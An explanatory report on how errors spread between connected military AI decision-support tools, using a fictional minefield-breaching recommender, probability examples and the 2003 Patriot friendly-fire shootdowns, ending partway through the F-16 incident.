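# How failures spread between networked military AI tools, and how to test for them

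## How battlefield planning tools are connected

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to gather data, describe a situation or recommend actions to the people who decide. Military staffs use such systems to find and rank targets, plan routes, forecast supplies and draft orders. Most of these jobs depend on one another. For example, how much ammunition an artillery unit needs depends on the targets it will fire at, and whether the ammunition arrives depends on the roads. Armies therefore connect the tools so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. This saves a lot of work, but it also means that a mistake in one tool, or in a map that several tools read, can end up in a plan even if everything else works properly. Testing each tool separately will often miss the problem, because each may work correctly on its own.

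### What the software does

Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of these systems. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes them by six functions: ingest, generate, enable, automate, share and interface. One of its two case studies, keeping artillery units supplied with ammunition, is a good illustration because nothing in it is unusual.

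Supplying the guns with ammunition takes four steps. First, staff forecast how much the guns will need from the planned targets and the pace of operations. Second, they collect reports from every unit on its stock, what it has fired and what it expects to need over the next one to three days. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Third, staff write the order. Fourth, they plan the deliveries, which require trucks, crews, passable roads, some idea of the threats along them, and the agreement of commanders whose ground the convoys will cross. Much of this work is still done with spreadsheets, slides, email and voice calls. The connected version of this process is a proposal, though parts of it may already be in development.

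In such a system, the ingest function takes in very different kinds of data (stock reports, truck locations, weather, imagery, even social media) and ties them together in one knowledge base that the software keeps up to date. The generate function draws on that base to produce what a particular user needs. A logistics planner would get a list of the units most likely to run short, with options for resupplying them, and an air defender would get a list of threatening aircraft. The enable function lets users build their own displays and workflows. The automate function handles the steps that follow a decision, such as formatting and sending an ammunition order once a commander approves it. The share function gives other authorized users the same knowledge base, filtered by what each may see. The interface function exchanges data directly with older military systems, so nobody has to retype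 figures.

The ingest, share and interface functions matter most for the spread of errors because they carry data between tools. Automation also matters because it leaves people less time to notice a wrong result before it takes effect.

### Why armed forces connect them

Tools that are not connected also fail. Major General Patrick Ellis worked on the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control, a new system for linking its battlefield software. In *How the Army Is Putting the Commander Back in Command and Control*, Ellis (2025) describes tactical information kept in separate programs, in a sergeant's notebook or on a piece of cardboard. Soldiers have to extract it, translate it, work on it in another system and translate it back. Each copy can introduce an error or go out of date. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a more serious case from air targeting. If new information moves a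 target onto the no-strike list while a planner is still working from yesterday's spreadsheet, the strike can kill civilians.

Ammunition management has the same problem. In September 2026 the Army gave a subsidiary of the software company Palantir a $48.1 million contract to replace nine separate ammunition-management systems. *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* (Terrill, 2026) cites an earlier complaint in an Army journal that changes to training schedules might not reach the rest of the process in real time, and that lower-level forecasts often rested on assumptions and past trends. A fair judgment of connected tools has to compare their failures with those of separate systems like these.

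The Maven Smart System, also from Palantir, shows how quickly these tools have become connected. It combines satellite images, other sensor data and reports, applies image-recognition algorithms to them, and supports the staff work between identifying a possible target and approving a strike. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with Maven in August 2020. That test did not go especially well, but by 2022 the system was central to the corps' targeting. Maven had 20,000 active users in 2025. A senior Pentagon official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 that September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Marine Corps expanded its own licensing on October 1 (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026).

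Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyze data, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Having fewer systems leaves fewer places where data can get garbled in transit, but separate systems could disagree with each other, which is sometimes the only warning a staff gets that something is wrong. Supply is less integrated than targeting. Stanley conceded in September that the department was not yet good at integrating its supply chains and logistics, Harper reported.

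The best-known argument for all this is that far fewer people can do the same targeting work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that in 2022, 20 people did targeting work that had required 2,000 during the 2003 war in Iraq. The figure goes back to Probasco (2024). *Building the Tech Coalition* found that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, could match the performance of the 2003 cell that handled urgent targets. Many regard that earlier cell as the most efficient in US military history, and it had the benefit of more than two thousand staff. The study is based on interviews with members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and on observation of one development exercise.

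That comparison measures only staff numbers. It includes no rate of misidentified targets for either group and no count of bad recommendations caught in time, so it is no evidence that the 20 were right as often as the 2,000. The settings also differ, since the corps developed and practiced its method in exercises and the 2003 cell was fighting a war. The two numbers may also count different things, since one is the membership of a cell and the other is the staff a cell could draw on. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph whose author watched the corps' experiments over four years, restates the comparison more cautiously, as 20 people doing what had taken "significantly more people." The saving in labor is probably real and very large.

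Cutting staff may also remove an informal check on the data. Some of the missing people presumably only moved data around, but people who do this by hand sometimes notice that it looks odd. Army leaders hope that Maven will help units make a thousand targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people shared the work evenly, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list reduced cross-checking among the risks, because staff may assume that the system has already done it. CSET had warned in 2025 of the related habit of over-trusting machine output.

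### Layers, and the people at the end

Ellis describes the Army's design as having four layers. The transport layer moves data over satellites, radios and private 5G networks. The integration layer uses machine learning to sort, organize and verify the incoming data. The data layer stores the result where any application can read it. The application layer contains the programs soldiers use, on anything from a command-post screen to a handheld device. Older Army systems kept each function separate, with one complete system for artillery and another for logistics.

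In Ellis's example, the intelligence application marks an enemy position with a red "X" on the map, and the artillery application shows the same X in the same location. As the guns fire, the logistics application tracks the remaining rounds and can predict when the guns will need more. Ellis rightly presents this as a benefit. But if the X is in the wrong place, the guns will fire at empty ground, and the logistics application will still accurately predict when they need more rounds.

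How long such a mistake lasts depends partly on the kind of data it is in. Pfaff divides military data into foundational data, such as geography, policy and supply networks; contextual data, which commanders use to understand an operation; and situational data, which connect directly to sensors and weapons. Foundational data change slowly and serve as a common reference for everything else, so an error in them can last longer and spread further than a single bad sensor reading, which the next reading may correct.

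People work at the end of the chain of tools, and usually in the middle too. In Maven, as Probasco describes it, the software highlights images, intelligence analysts review them, a request goes up the chain of command for approval, and a firing unit receives the task. Analysts then assess the damage, and their assessments can go back into the system, where they may inform the next plan. An approver's ability to catch an error depends on what the screen shows. Pfaff expects staff to spend less time assembling the picture and more time testing what it means. That is a good trade as long as they can still see the underlying data, because an officer who sees only a finished symbol has little to test.

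### How things go wrong

A component is one tool, model or database within a larger connected system. An interface is the point where one component passes data to another, together with the format and meaning that both are supposed to share. Data can arrive in the right format and still be misinterpreted. If a depot's database counts pallets and the ordering tool reads the number as single rounds, the order will be wrong even though a whole number arrived in the right field. Upstream components supply data to a given tool, and downstream components use its output. In the resupply case, the stock database is upstream of the forecast, and the delivery planner is downstream of it. A shared input is a data source, map, sensor feed or model that two or more components depend on.

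*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes how a problem in one component spreads to another. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a bug or a mistyped figure. An error is the resulting incorrect part of the system's state. A failure occurs when the system delivers incorrect service. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the wrong value or never uses it. If an error does reach the interface, the component delivers something incorrect to the next component. That incorrect input is an external fault for the receiving component and causes a new error there, which may spread in the same way.

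Failure propagation is the spread of an error from one component to others that accept it as valid. Acceptance matters because a downstream component could check what it receives. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence and measure it by how little a component does to guard against failures in the components that supply it. By that measure, a designer who puts no check at an interface has trusted the supplying component completely, perhaps without deciding to.

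A common-cause failure occurs when several components fail together because of one shared cause. It is easy to confuse with propagation, and both are easy to confuse with a fault in a single tool.

Probasco reports that soldiers using Maven noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. The weakness was in a single component, its users could see it, and testing the algorithm on bad-weather data would also have revealed it.

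In a hypothetical example, an artillery unit has 40 rounds left, but a clerk reports 400. The forecasting tool correctly calculates that a unit with 400 rounds is well supplied, so the ordering tool leaves it off the order and the delivery planner sends the trucks elsewhere. The unit runs out of ammunition, even though all three tools worked as designed and would pass a test that used correct data. A simple check at the point of entry could have prevented this by flagging that a unit with 60 rounds that morning and no deliveries since could not have 400.

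Tools can fail from a common cause even when no error spreads from one to another. Suppose that one tool picks the convoy's route and another, built separately, estimates its arrival time, and that both use a map on which a destroyed bridge is still standing. Both will be wrong, although neither passes anything to the other, and a planner who compares them will find that they agree. *Common cause failures*, a chapter in a University of Idaho textbook on risk, warns that standard reliability models may dangerously underestimate risk because a shared cause destroys the benefit of having a second component.

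In a hypothetical example, two tools are each wrong one time in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong together about one time in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1). If all their errors come from the shared map, both will be wrong together one time in ten, and the second tool adds no protection. Even if the map causes only a tenth of each tool's errors and the rest are unrelated, both will be wrong together about 1.8 times in a hundred, nearly twice as often as if they shared no map.

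The remedies differ. A bad tool needs repair, a chain needs checks at its interfaces, and a common cause needs a second, independent source. A shared data layer, however, can turn one of these kinds of failure into another. Once the clerk's 400 is in the common store, it becomes a shared input, so the forecast, the commander's dashboard and the readiness report sent to headquarters all match. A correction would spread just as quickly, which would not happen with separate spreadsheets, although orders already sent would stand until somebody recalled them. But somebody must first suspect the number, which is hard when every screen in the headquarters shows the same 400.

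## A breaching recommender: one error followed through the tools around it

The clerk who reported 400 rounds made an ordinary slip, and a check on the number could have caught it. Errors can also arise between two programs that both work as their designers intended, if the same empty patch of a map means something different in each. The choice of where to break through a minefield shows how much damage such an error can do, because it draws on several tools at once and is hard to reverse once troops are moving.

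### Choosing where to breach

Breaching an obstacle means opening a lane through mines, ditches, wire or walls so that the rest of the force can pass, usually while the enemy is watching and shooting. Forecast International's *U.S. Army Eyes New Autonomous Breaching Vehicle with BaDGER Program* (2025) quotes an Army notice that lists the engineers' tasks as detection (finding the obstacles), reduction (destroying or removing enough of them to make a lane), proofing (checking that the lane is clear) and marking (showing its edges so that drivers stay inside it). Under US doctrine, other troops meanwhile fire on the enemy weapons that cover the obstacle, hide the engineers behind smoke and hold the ground around the lane. According to *The US Army goes into the breach — without soldiers* (Sampson, 2026), the Army still assumes that it could lose half the force assigned to a deliberate breach.

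A brigade may get only one attempt to breach. Carvelli (2026) writes in *Successful Large-Scale Combat Operations Require Artificially Intelligent Breaching Munitions* that an armored engineer company has two to four assault breacher vehicles (mine-clearing machines built on a tank chassis) and that their readiness rates are 50 to 70 percent. A company on its own could therefore open one lane for vehicles, with a second breacher as backup. The defenses may also be deep. Russia's Surovikin line in Ukraine has an anti-vehicle ditch, a row of concrete spikes, and trenches from which soldiers can watch both.

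Staff who choose the site need to know what is in the ground, whether vehicles can reach the lane and leave it on the far side, which enemy weapons cover it, and whether their own guns, smoke and supply trucks can support an attack there. These considerations often conflict. The stretch with the fewest mines may be covered by the most enemy guns, or lead into a swamp. Staff also lack much of this information because the enemy tries to keep drones and scouts away.

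### The real tools behind the example

The closest thing to a published breaching recommender is a research program that the US Army opened to small companies in November 2021. *Machine Learning (ML) for Breach Routing* (US Army, 2021) describes algorithms that would locate the obstacles in a minefield, write a firing plan for an explosive breaching system and find the best path through the field. The work continues under an award of about $2 million to Cenith Innovations that runs from September 2025 to May 2027, according to HigherGov (2025), a database of government contracts.

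The 2021 program concerns the path through one minefield. The choice among several places to attack comes earlier, and no army appears to have published a tool that makes it by combining the outputs of other tools. Secrecy may be part of the reason. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note that security rules leave few public details or tests of automated planning systems. They propose a design for such a system in which every later step depends on an initial analysis of the terrain and the enemy. They warn that an imprecise analysis can produce a maneuver plan that fails, and they expect AI and better data fusion to make it more precise. Greater precision would reduce errors in the analysis, but not necessarily errors that arise when an accurate result changes meaning as it passes to the next tool.

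Components of a site recommender are easier to find than a complete one. In April 2026 the Army asked companies for software that recognizes mines and obstacles automatically. DefenseScoop's *Army eyeing automated target recognition tech to detect explosive hazards, battlefield obstacles* reports that the Army wants the software to reduce operators' workload and perform at least as well as trained operators on two measures, the probability of detecting a hazard and the rate of false alarms. The software would have to distinguish mines, tank ditches and concertina wire from clutter such as frisbees, tires and foliage. Both measures apply only to ground that a sensor has scanned, so a detector could score perfectly on them in a minefield that the drone had only half covered.

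No one knows how well such detectors work in battle. Carvelli cites a study in which researchers from Columbia University and the State University of New York at Binghamton trained an algorithm to detect the PFM-1, a Russian anti-personnel mine, with 91.8 percent accuracy in sand, grass and rubble. Carvelli, an Army engineer officer who wants more of this work, acknowledges that the researchers constructed the environments, included only one type of mine and worked in peacetime. Russia has used 13 variants of anti-personnel mine and 13 of anti-tank mine in Ukraine.

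Even if the 91.8 percent accuracy held in combat, the detector would miss many mines. If it had a 91.8 percent chance of finding each mine, and each miss were independent of the others, it would find every mine in a ten-mine lane only about 43 percent of the time (0.918 to the tenth power). This is only an illustration, because accuracy in a study is not quite the same as the chance of finding each mine, but it explains why engineers prove a lane before they send vehicles down it.

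The Army is already putting detections on shared maps. *The C5ISR Center uses AI, ML to transform countermine operations* (Richardson, 2025) describes a test in which soldiers scanned an area with a drone, a robot dog and a handheld mine detector, and saw the results on common displays. *Army researchers modernize breaching for ground platforms through AI-enabled explosive hazard detection* (Lafontaine, 2026) describes a newer prototype from the same Army research center. It mounts an AI detector on vehicles and robots, and reports explosive threats in real time to a picture shared by the crews and the command post. The center still considers ground systems essential because some threats are invisible from the air.

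An Army engineer told Defense One (2024) that no single camera can find everything, and that soldiers whose drones carry only one type of sensor have to combine the views from several flights by hand. This older method is slow, but it has one advantage over the networked tools, because a soldier who lays the strips of imagery side by side can see any gaps between them.

Connected breaching tools may reach units fairly soon. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Army used autonomous trucks, drone swarms, mine detection and robotic breaching equipment on the same obstacle problem at Fort Bragg in August 2026. The Army has made breaching a priority for the autonomous systems it wants to field by fiscal 2028. *U.S. Army selects four contractors for Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability* (John, 2026) reports that the Army has also chosen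 four companies to build machines that breach minefields under enemy fire, and that a unit will assess the machines in early 2027.

### Three sites and six tools

This example and its numbers are fictional. A brigade can attack at one of three sites: north, center or south. An obstacle detector searches drone photographs for mines. A terrain model uses a separate map to rate how easily vehicles can cross the ground. An enemy-position estimator looks for guns and missile teams, mainly in the same drone photographs. A recommender combines the three outputs into a score for each site and ranks the sites.

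Two more tools build on the result. A fires-and-smoke planner decides which guns fire at which targets and where to put the smoke. Real breaches need this coordination. In an April 2026 exercise with artillery, mortars and maneuver units, the 10th Mountain Division tested an unmanned truck that lays an explosive line across a minefield, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army tests autonomous SLICE mine-breaching system*. A supply planner then assigns explosives, fuel and ammunition to trucks and picks their road.

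The recommender starts each site at 100 points. It subtracts 3 points for every mine, 10 for every enemy position that covers the site, and up to 20 for difficult ground. The drone had photographed only a fifth of the south site when a weak battery forced it to turn back.

| | North | Center | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the ground photographed | 95% | 90% | 20% |
| Mines detected | 12 | 9 | 3 |
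| Enemy positions found | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Points off for difficult ground | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Score if blank ground counts as clear | 34 | 48 | 66 |
| Score if blank ground is mined as densely as the rest | 32 | 45 | 30 |

The recommender uses the fifth row, which puts the south site first by 18 points. The last row makes a crude correction by scaling up the count. Three mines in a fifth of the ground suggest about 15 in all of it, and at that density the south site ranks last. Three finds are too few for a precise estimate, so the true number could easily be 5, which would give the site a score of 60, or 30, which would give it minus 15. The recommender reports a single score of 66, even though the photographs support a range that wide.

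### How the blank becomes a plan

Drones often return without covering the whole area. That isn't an error yet, and anyone who looks at the flight track can see the gap. The detector searches the photographs it has, finds three mines and correctly lists their coordinates, but the list doesn't show which areas the drone missed.

The error arises at the interface, when the detector's results are handed over as a list. Until then, each square of ground is recorded as one where the detector found a mine, one where it searched and found none, or one it has no image of. The list includes only the squares with mines. The recommender needs a value for every square to calculate a score, so its programmers had it enter zero for all the others. Squares that were never searched therefore get the same value as squares that were searched and are apparently clear. File formats for gridded maps usually reserve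 a special value for missing data, which would have prevented this, but a plain list of points has none.

Both teams of programmers could defend their work, and each tool would pass its own tests. One team promised a list of detected mines and delivered it, but the other team needed a count of mines and treated that list as the count.

Object-based production, a common way of organizing military data, may encourage the confusion. Pfaff describes it as a system that keeps a record for each person, place or thing, to which every source adds information. A mine gets a record when somebody finds it, but an unsearched field gets one only if the designer made the system record searches as well as finds.

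Information about confidence can disappear at the same point. Detectors typically attach a probability to each possible find and discard those below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 percent and ten objects at one site each have a 40 percent chance of being a mine. If those probabilities are accurate, about four are mines, but the recommender receives none of them. An object that is 51 percent likely to be a mine and one that is 99 percent likely both reach the recommender simply as mines. Pfaff warns that AI can distort a staff's understanding if the staff treats probability as certainty, and here the software has already turned probabilities into certainties before the staff sees anything.

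The recommender now adds up its inputs. Three is a plausible number of mines, so a check for impossible values would not catch the error. The enemy-position estimator worked from the same incomplete photographs and found only one gun near the south site. Both inputs make the site look lightly defended because both depend on those photographs. Only the terrain model, which uses a separate map, correctly rates the south site worst, but its 15 points are too few to offset the mines and guns that the drone never photographed.

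The fires-and-smoke planner receives only the chosen site's location, not the score, the margin or the share of ground photographed. It assigns guns to suppress the one known enemy position and places smoke to block the view from that position. Any other enemy gun near the south site will have a clear line of sight to the engineers. The supply planner loads enough explosives for three mines.

How much that shortage matters depends on the clearing method. For nearly 40 years the Army has relied on a rocket-launched line of explosives that blasts a strip through a minefield and works on undetected mines as well as detected ones. *Autonomous Breaching System will surpass legacy systems to enhance breaching operations* (Richardson, 2026) describes a newer system that pairs AI detection with precise neutralization, so that engineers need not fire a whole line charge at a single mine. This saves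 explosives and keeps soldiers farther away, but it leaves undetected mines in place, so a gap in the photographs is more dangerous than it was with the line charge.

The officer who still has to approve the plan sees a site well ahead of the alternatives, with a fire plan and a supply plan that fit it. They fit because the later tools took the site as settled, but the officer may mistake this agreement for confirmation. A good record would make that mistake more likely. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) takes up an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it closely. If the recommender had picked nineteen good sites in a row, few officers would ask whether anyone had checked the twentieth.

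In Carvelli's design, soldiers validate and redirect the process throughout. That would be a safeguard if their screens showed which ground the drone had missed. Otherwise, the first reliable check comes when the engineers proof the lane, and by then they are already in the minefield.

A simple check was possible much earlier. The detector could have sent the share of each site's ground that had been photographed along with its list, and the recommender could have been set not to score any site where that share was below, say, 80 percent. A tester could expose the flaw just as easily by deleting some photographs and checking whether the site's score went up.

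A real army might avoid this mistake, since programmers know about missing data and a brigade would normally send scouts before committing itself. The Army's public accounts describe how detections reach the shared map but not how the map marks unscanned ground, so they are no evidence that its displays have this flaw. The risk is probably greatest where different companies build the two sides of an interface, which the Army is deliberately making easier. The technical lead of the vehicle-mounted detector told Lafontaine that the Army will be able to add the best algorithms "from any source, at any time." This is sensible for other reasons, but each new detector brings its own convention for what an empty result means.

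Treating every blank as mined would be safer for the engineers, but the recommender would then reject any site that drones could not photograph, and an enemy who noticed could steer the attack by shooting down drones. A better approach is to keep "unknown" as a separate state and estimate the risk there. *RELand* (2023) does this for humanitarian demining, using past mine incidents and features of the area to estimate where mines are likely. A newly laid minefield has no such history, but the Army wanted the breach-routing program's algorithm to learn from expected minefield patterns as well as from the obstacles themselves. An estimate based on those patterns could fill the gap, provided that the next tool could tell it apart from an observation.

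### Why ranking makes it worse

The blank pushed the south site's score in one direction, but ranking would cause problems even if every error were random. A site can rank first because it is the best or because its error raised its score the most, and picking the top score selects for both. The chosen site therefore tends to fall short of its score, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

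Suppose three sites are equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent, average zero and follow the same normal distribution (a bell curve). Each score is right on average, but the highest of the three is too high by an average of 3/(2√π) standard deviations, or about 0.85. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the winning site will on average look about 8.5 points better than it is, even though no tool has malfunctioned. With ten equally good sites, the figure would be about 15 points.

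The result depends on those assumptions. If one site really is far better than the others, it will usually rank first on merit, and the overstatement will be smaller. An error common to all three sites does not change the ranking. For example, if poor light made the detector miss the same number of mines at every site, all three scores would rise equally.

Unequal information makes the curse worse. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points at two of the sites and 30 points at the third, which the drone has barely covered. All three sites are still equally good, but the third now ranks first about 43 percent of the time, up from 33 percent. The winner's score is overstated by about 15 points on average, up from 8.5. The poorly observed site ranks last as often as it ranks first, but nobody attacks the site that ranks last, so only the errors that make a site look too good have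 consequences.

The usual remedy is to pull every score toward a typical value, and to pull the least certain scores the most. Suppose we estimate from past breaches that a typical score is 45, and that the true quality of sites varies around it with a standard deviation of 10. Each score then keeps a fraction of its distance from 45, equal to the variance of true quality divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. For the north and center sites, with errors of 10 points, the fraction is 100/(100 + 100), or one half. For the south site, with errors of 30 points, it is 100/(100 + 900), or one tenth.

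The scores become 39.5 for the north, 46.5 for the center and 47.1 for the south, which cuts the south site's lead from 18 points to 0.6. The south still leads because the remedy is for random errors, and the zeros in the blank squares always favor the same site. But so small a lead is a good reason to send the drone back. The calculation depends on knowing that the south site's score is less certain than the others, and the interface discarded that information. If the recommender gave all three sites the same weight of one half, the south site would lead by nine points.

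### Chains and cross-checks

The brigade's plan is sound only if all six tools are right. If each is right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all six will be right about 74 percent of the time (0.95⁶). About one plan in four would contain an error, even though each tool's 95 percent accuracy figure would be true. For the whole chain to be right 95 percent of the time, each tool would need to be about 99.1 percent accurate.

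Shared causes of error, by themselves, raise the chance that all six tools are right. Suppose each tool is still wrong 5 percent of the time, but every error comes from one bad map that misleads all six together. All six are then right 95 percent of the time. If only a fifth of each tool's errors come from the map and the rest are independent, the figure is about 77 percent, slightly better than the 74 percent for fully independent errors. The figure is lowest, at 70 percent, when no two tools ever fail on the same plan.

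The average number of wrong tools per plan is 0.3 in all these cases. A shared cause concentrates the errors in fewer plans, so more plans have none. This holds only if each tool stays as accurate as before. If some tools give up a better map to use a common one, the chain becomes less reliable because the common map is worse.

Cross-checks, by contrast, fail only if all of them are wrong together, as with the two convoy tools that relied on the same outdated map. Suppose that three independent checks each miss 10 percent of bad sites. All three miss the same site in 0.1³, or 0.1 percent, of cases. Now suppose that a fifth of each check's misses come from one cause that defeats all three. That cause alone lets through 2 percent of bad sites, twenty times as many as before, and the remaining, independent misses add only about 0.05 percentage points.

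Adding more checks of the same kind hardly helps. Ten of them would still let through 2 percent of errors, because the shared cause makes all ten fail. Improving the checks helps just as little if it reduces only their independent misses. In the brigade's case, a second detector, the enemy-position estimator and a human analyst might serve as three checks on the south site. If all three work from photographs taken on the same interrupted flight, none can find a mine outside the pictures. A patrol or a second flight would help more than several more reviews of those photographs.

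The tools themselves can also be a shared cause of errors. The detection lead for the Autonomous Breaching System told Richardson that its detection software will run on any system with visible and infrared cameras. Reusing the software is sensible, but if a drone, a truck and a robot dog all run it, all three may miss a mine it hasn't learned to recognize, even if they photograph the mine from different sides. Using software from different makers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because separately built AI models can make the same mistakes.

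### When reports agree

Staff also need to know how confident they can be when several tools report the same thing. Suppose a detector reports "clear" 90 percent of the time on clear ground and 20 percent of the time on mined ground. A "clear" report is then 4.5 times as likely on clear ground as on mined ground (0.9/0.2). Multiplying the odds that the ground is clear by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives the odds after the report.

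If the odds of clear ground were even beforehand, one report raises them to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 81.8 percent. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 4.5 three times, to about 91 to 1, or 98.9 percent. But if all three are readings of one picture and the later two only repeat the first, the later two add no evidence, and the probability should stay at 81.8 percent. A staff that counts them as three independent reports would put the chance of mines at about 1 percent when it is about 18 percent.

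The two cases can look identical on the shared map. The detector marks the south lane as clear, the fires planner draws a lane there, and the supply planner sends a convoy along it. An officer could easily count three confirmations, although two of the tools never examined the ground. The officer could tell the cases apart by provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, when, and what each tool did to it. That record would let the officer trace all three symbols back to one drone flight.

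For most of the south site, even 81.8 percent is too high, because the drone took no pictures there. If a weak battery is the only reason for the gap, a blank is equally likely over mined and clear ground, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. The gap also makes the map less reliable for the ground that the drone did photograph, as long as nobody can tell which parts those are. Suppose the drone missed half the area and the map shows that half as "clear". The map then shows 95 percent of clear ground and 60 percent of mined ground as clear. The likelihood ratio falls from 4.5 to about 1.6, and a square marked "clear" justifies only about 61 percent confidence that the ground is clear.

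Gaps in drone images of a battlefield often have causes other than a weak battery. Defense One points out that drones big enough to carry several sensors are easier to shoot down, and *RELand* rests on the observation that armed forces do not lay mines at random. An army that has mined a stretch of ground may well defend the air above it too. Suppose that drones fail to photograph 40 percent of mined ground and only 20 percent of clear ground. A gap is then twice as likely over mined ground. Staff who began with even odds should put the chance that unphotographed ground is clear at one in three, but the recommender in the example gives that ground the top score.

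## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the breaching example, ground that no drone had photographed counted as clear. In 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defense system treated missing information the opposite way. If an aircraft did not answer a coded radio challenge, the system counted its silence as one sign that it was an enemy missile. That rule contributed to the shootdown of a British Tornado by a Patriot missile during the invasion of Iraq. Within the next eleven days, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar, and Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Three aircrew died in the two shootdowns.

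A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and a battalion headquarters normally coordinates several batteries. Hawley (2017), who worked with the system for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, explains in *Patriot Wars* that an operator has to authorize each shot in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early 1970s system for fighting a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space, whereas Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft.

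The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 60 Patriot fire units, 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 2003. It judged eight of the nine engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, so 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against its own side. That was only about one shootdown for every 20,000 friendly flights. If every flight ran the same risk, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have had about a 5 percent chance of producing even one shootdown.

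### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, Tornado ZG710, the second of a pair returning from Iraq, was descending toward Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They challenged it, got no reply and fired in self-defense.

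American and British officials explained the loss differently. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to a failure in the aircraft's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the loss had no single cause. The Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), lists eight contributory factors.

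The first link was the identification signal. In identification friend or foe (IFF), a radar sends a challenge and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. Coalition forces used an encrypted form, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The Board of Inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, a missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault, and the navigator had checked the switches. Still, the Board found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any challenge during the mission. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended a confirmed challenge and reply after every takeoff, which could have exposed the fault if it had occurred by then.

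The Board was certain that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot. But the fault alone could not have destroyed the aircraft, because an aircraft that did not reply was in danger only if it also looked like a missile to a crew with no better information.

The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, and the Board concluded that this raised the probability of the accident. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis, calls the codes a double-check, but loading them would have made no difference if the power failure disabled the whole transponder. McCarthy also noticed a weakness in the checks on the ground. The people who verify an aircraft's codes would presumably use the same set they had just loaded, so they could confirm that the equipment worked but not that the codes were right.

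Patriot's computer identified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria might well have saved the aircraft, although the Board did not put it that strongly. The broad criteria alone were not enough to cause the loss, since a working transponder would have ruled the Tornado out.

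McCarthy points out that battalion headquarters could have passed on narrower settings by voice for the crew to type in. Few soldiers would probably have thought of it. An Army information paper, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (Douglas, 2003), lists "minimal" general knowledge of these start-up settings, and of how they affected the air battle, among the war's problems.

The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery that had proper voice and data links. The Board thought a wider picture would likely have helped the crew recognize a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. It also suspected that the isolation had made the Mode 1 codes harder to get. The missing equipment removed a chance to correct the mistake, but it did not cause the system to show the aircraft as a missile.

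The crew was the last remaining check, and they had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practiced mostly against generic threats and had little practice with false alarms. The rules of engagement let them fire in self-defense. The Board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A crew in the habit of waiting could therefore have prevented the shootdown, though this crew's habit of engaging early was dangerous only once the system had misclassified the aircraft.

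According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional development site, the battery interrogated the track again before it fired. The second challenge could not reveal the error because it went to the same transponder, which was not working. The lack of a reply had helped to classify the Tornado as a missile, and a second failure to reply seemed to confirm that classification.

The air route planners also contributed to the shootdown. The Tornado kept to the published speeds and heights, but the planners had set these without taking the Patriot batteries into account. The Board thought the aircraft might otherwise have flown a different route. The instructions for flying without IFF were misleading, and the crew did not know they needed them anyway.

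### The F-16 and the F/A-18

A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar, as Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported. Nobody was hurt. The crew of a different battery had shot down the Tornado after mistaking it for this type of missile.

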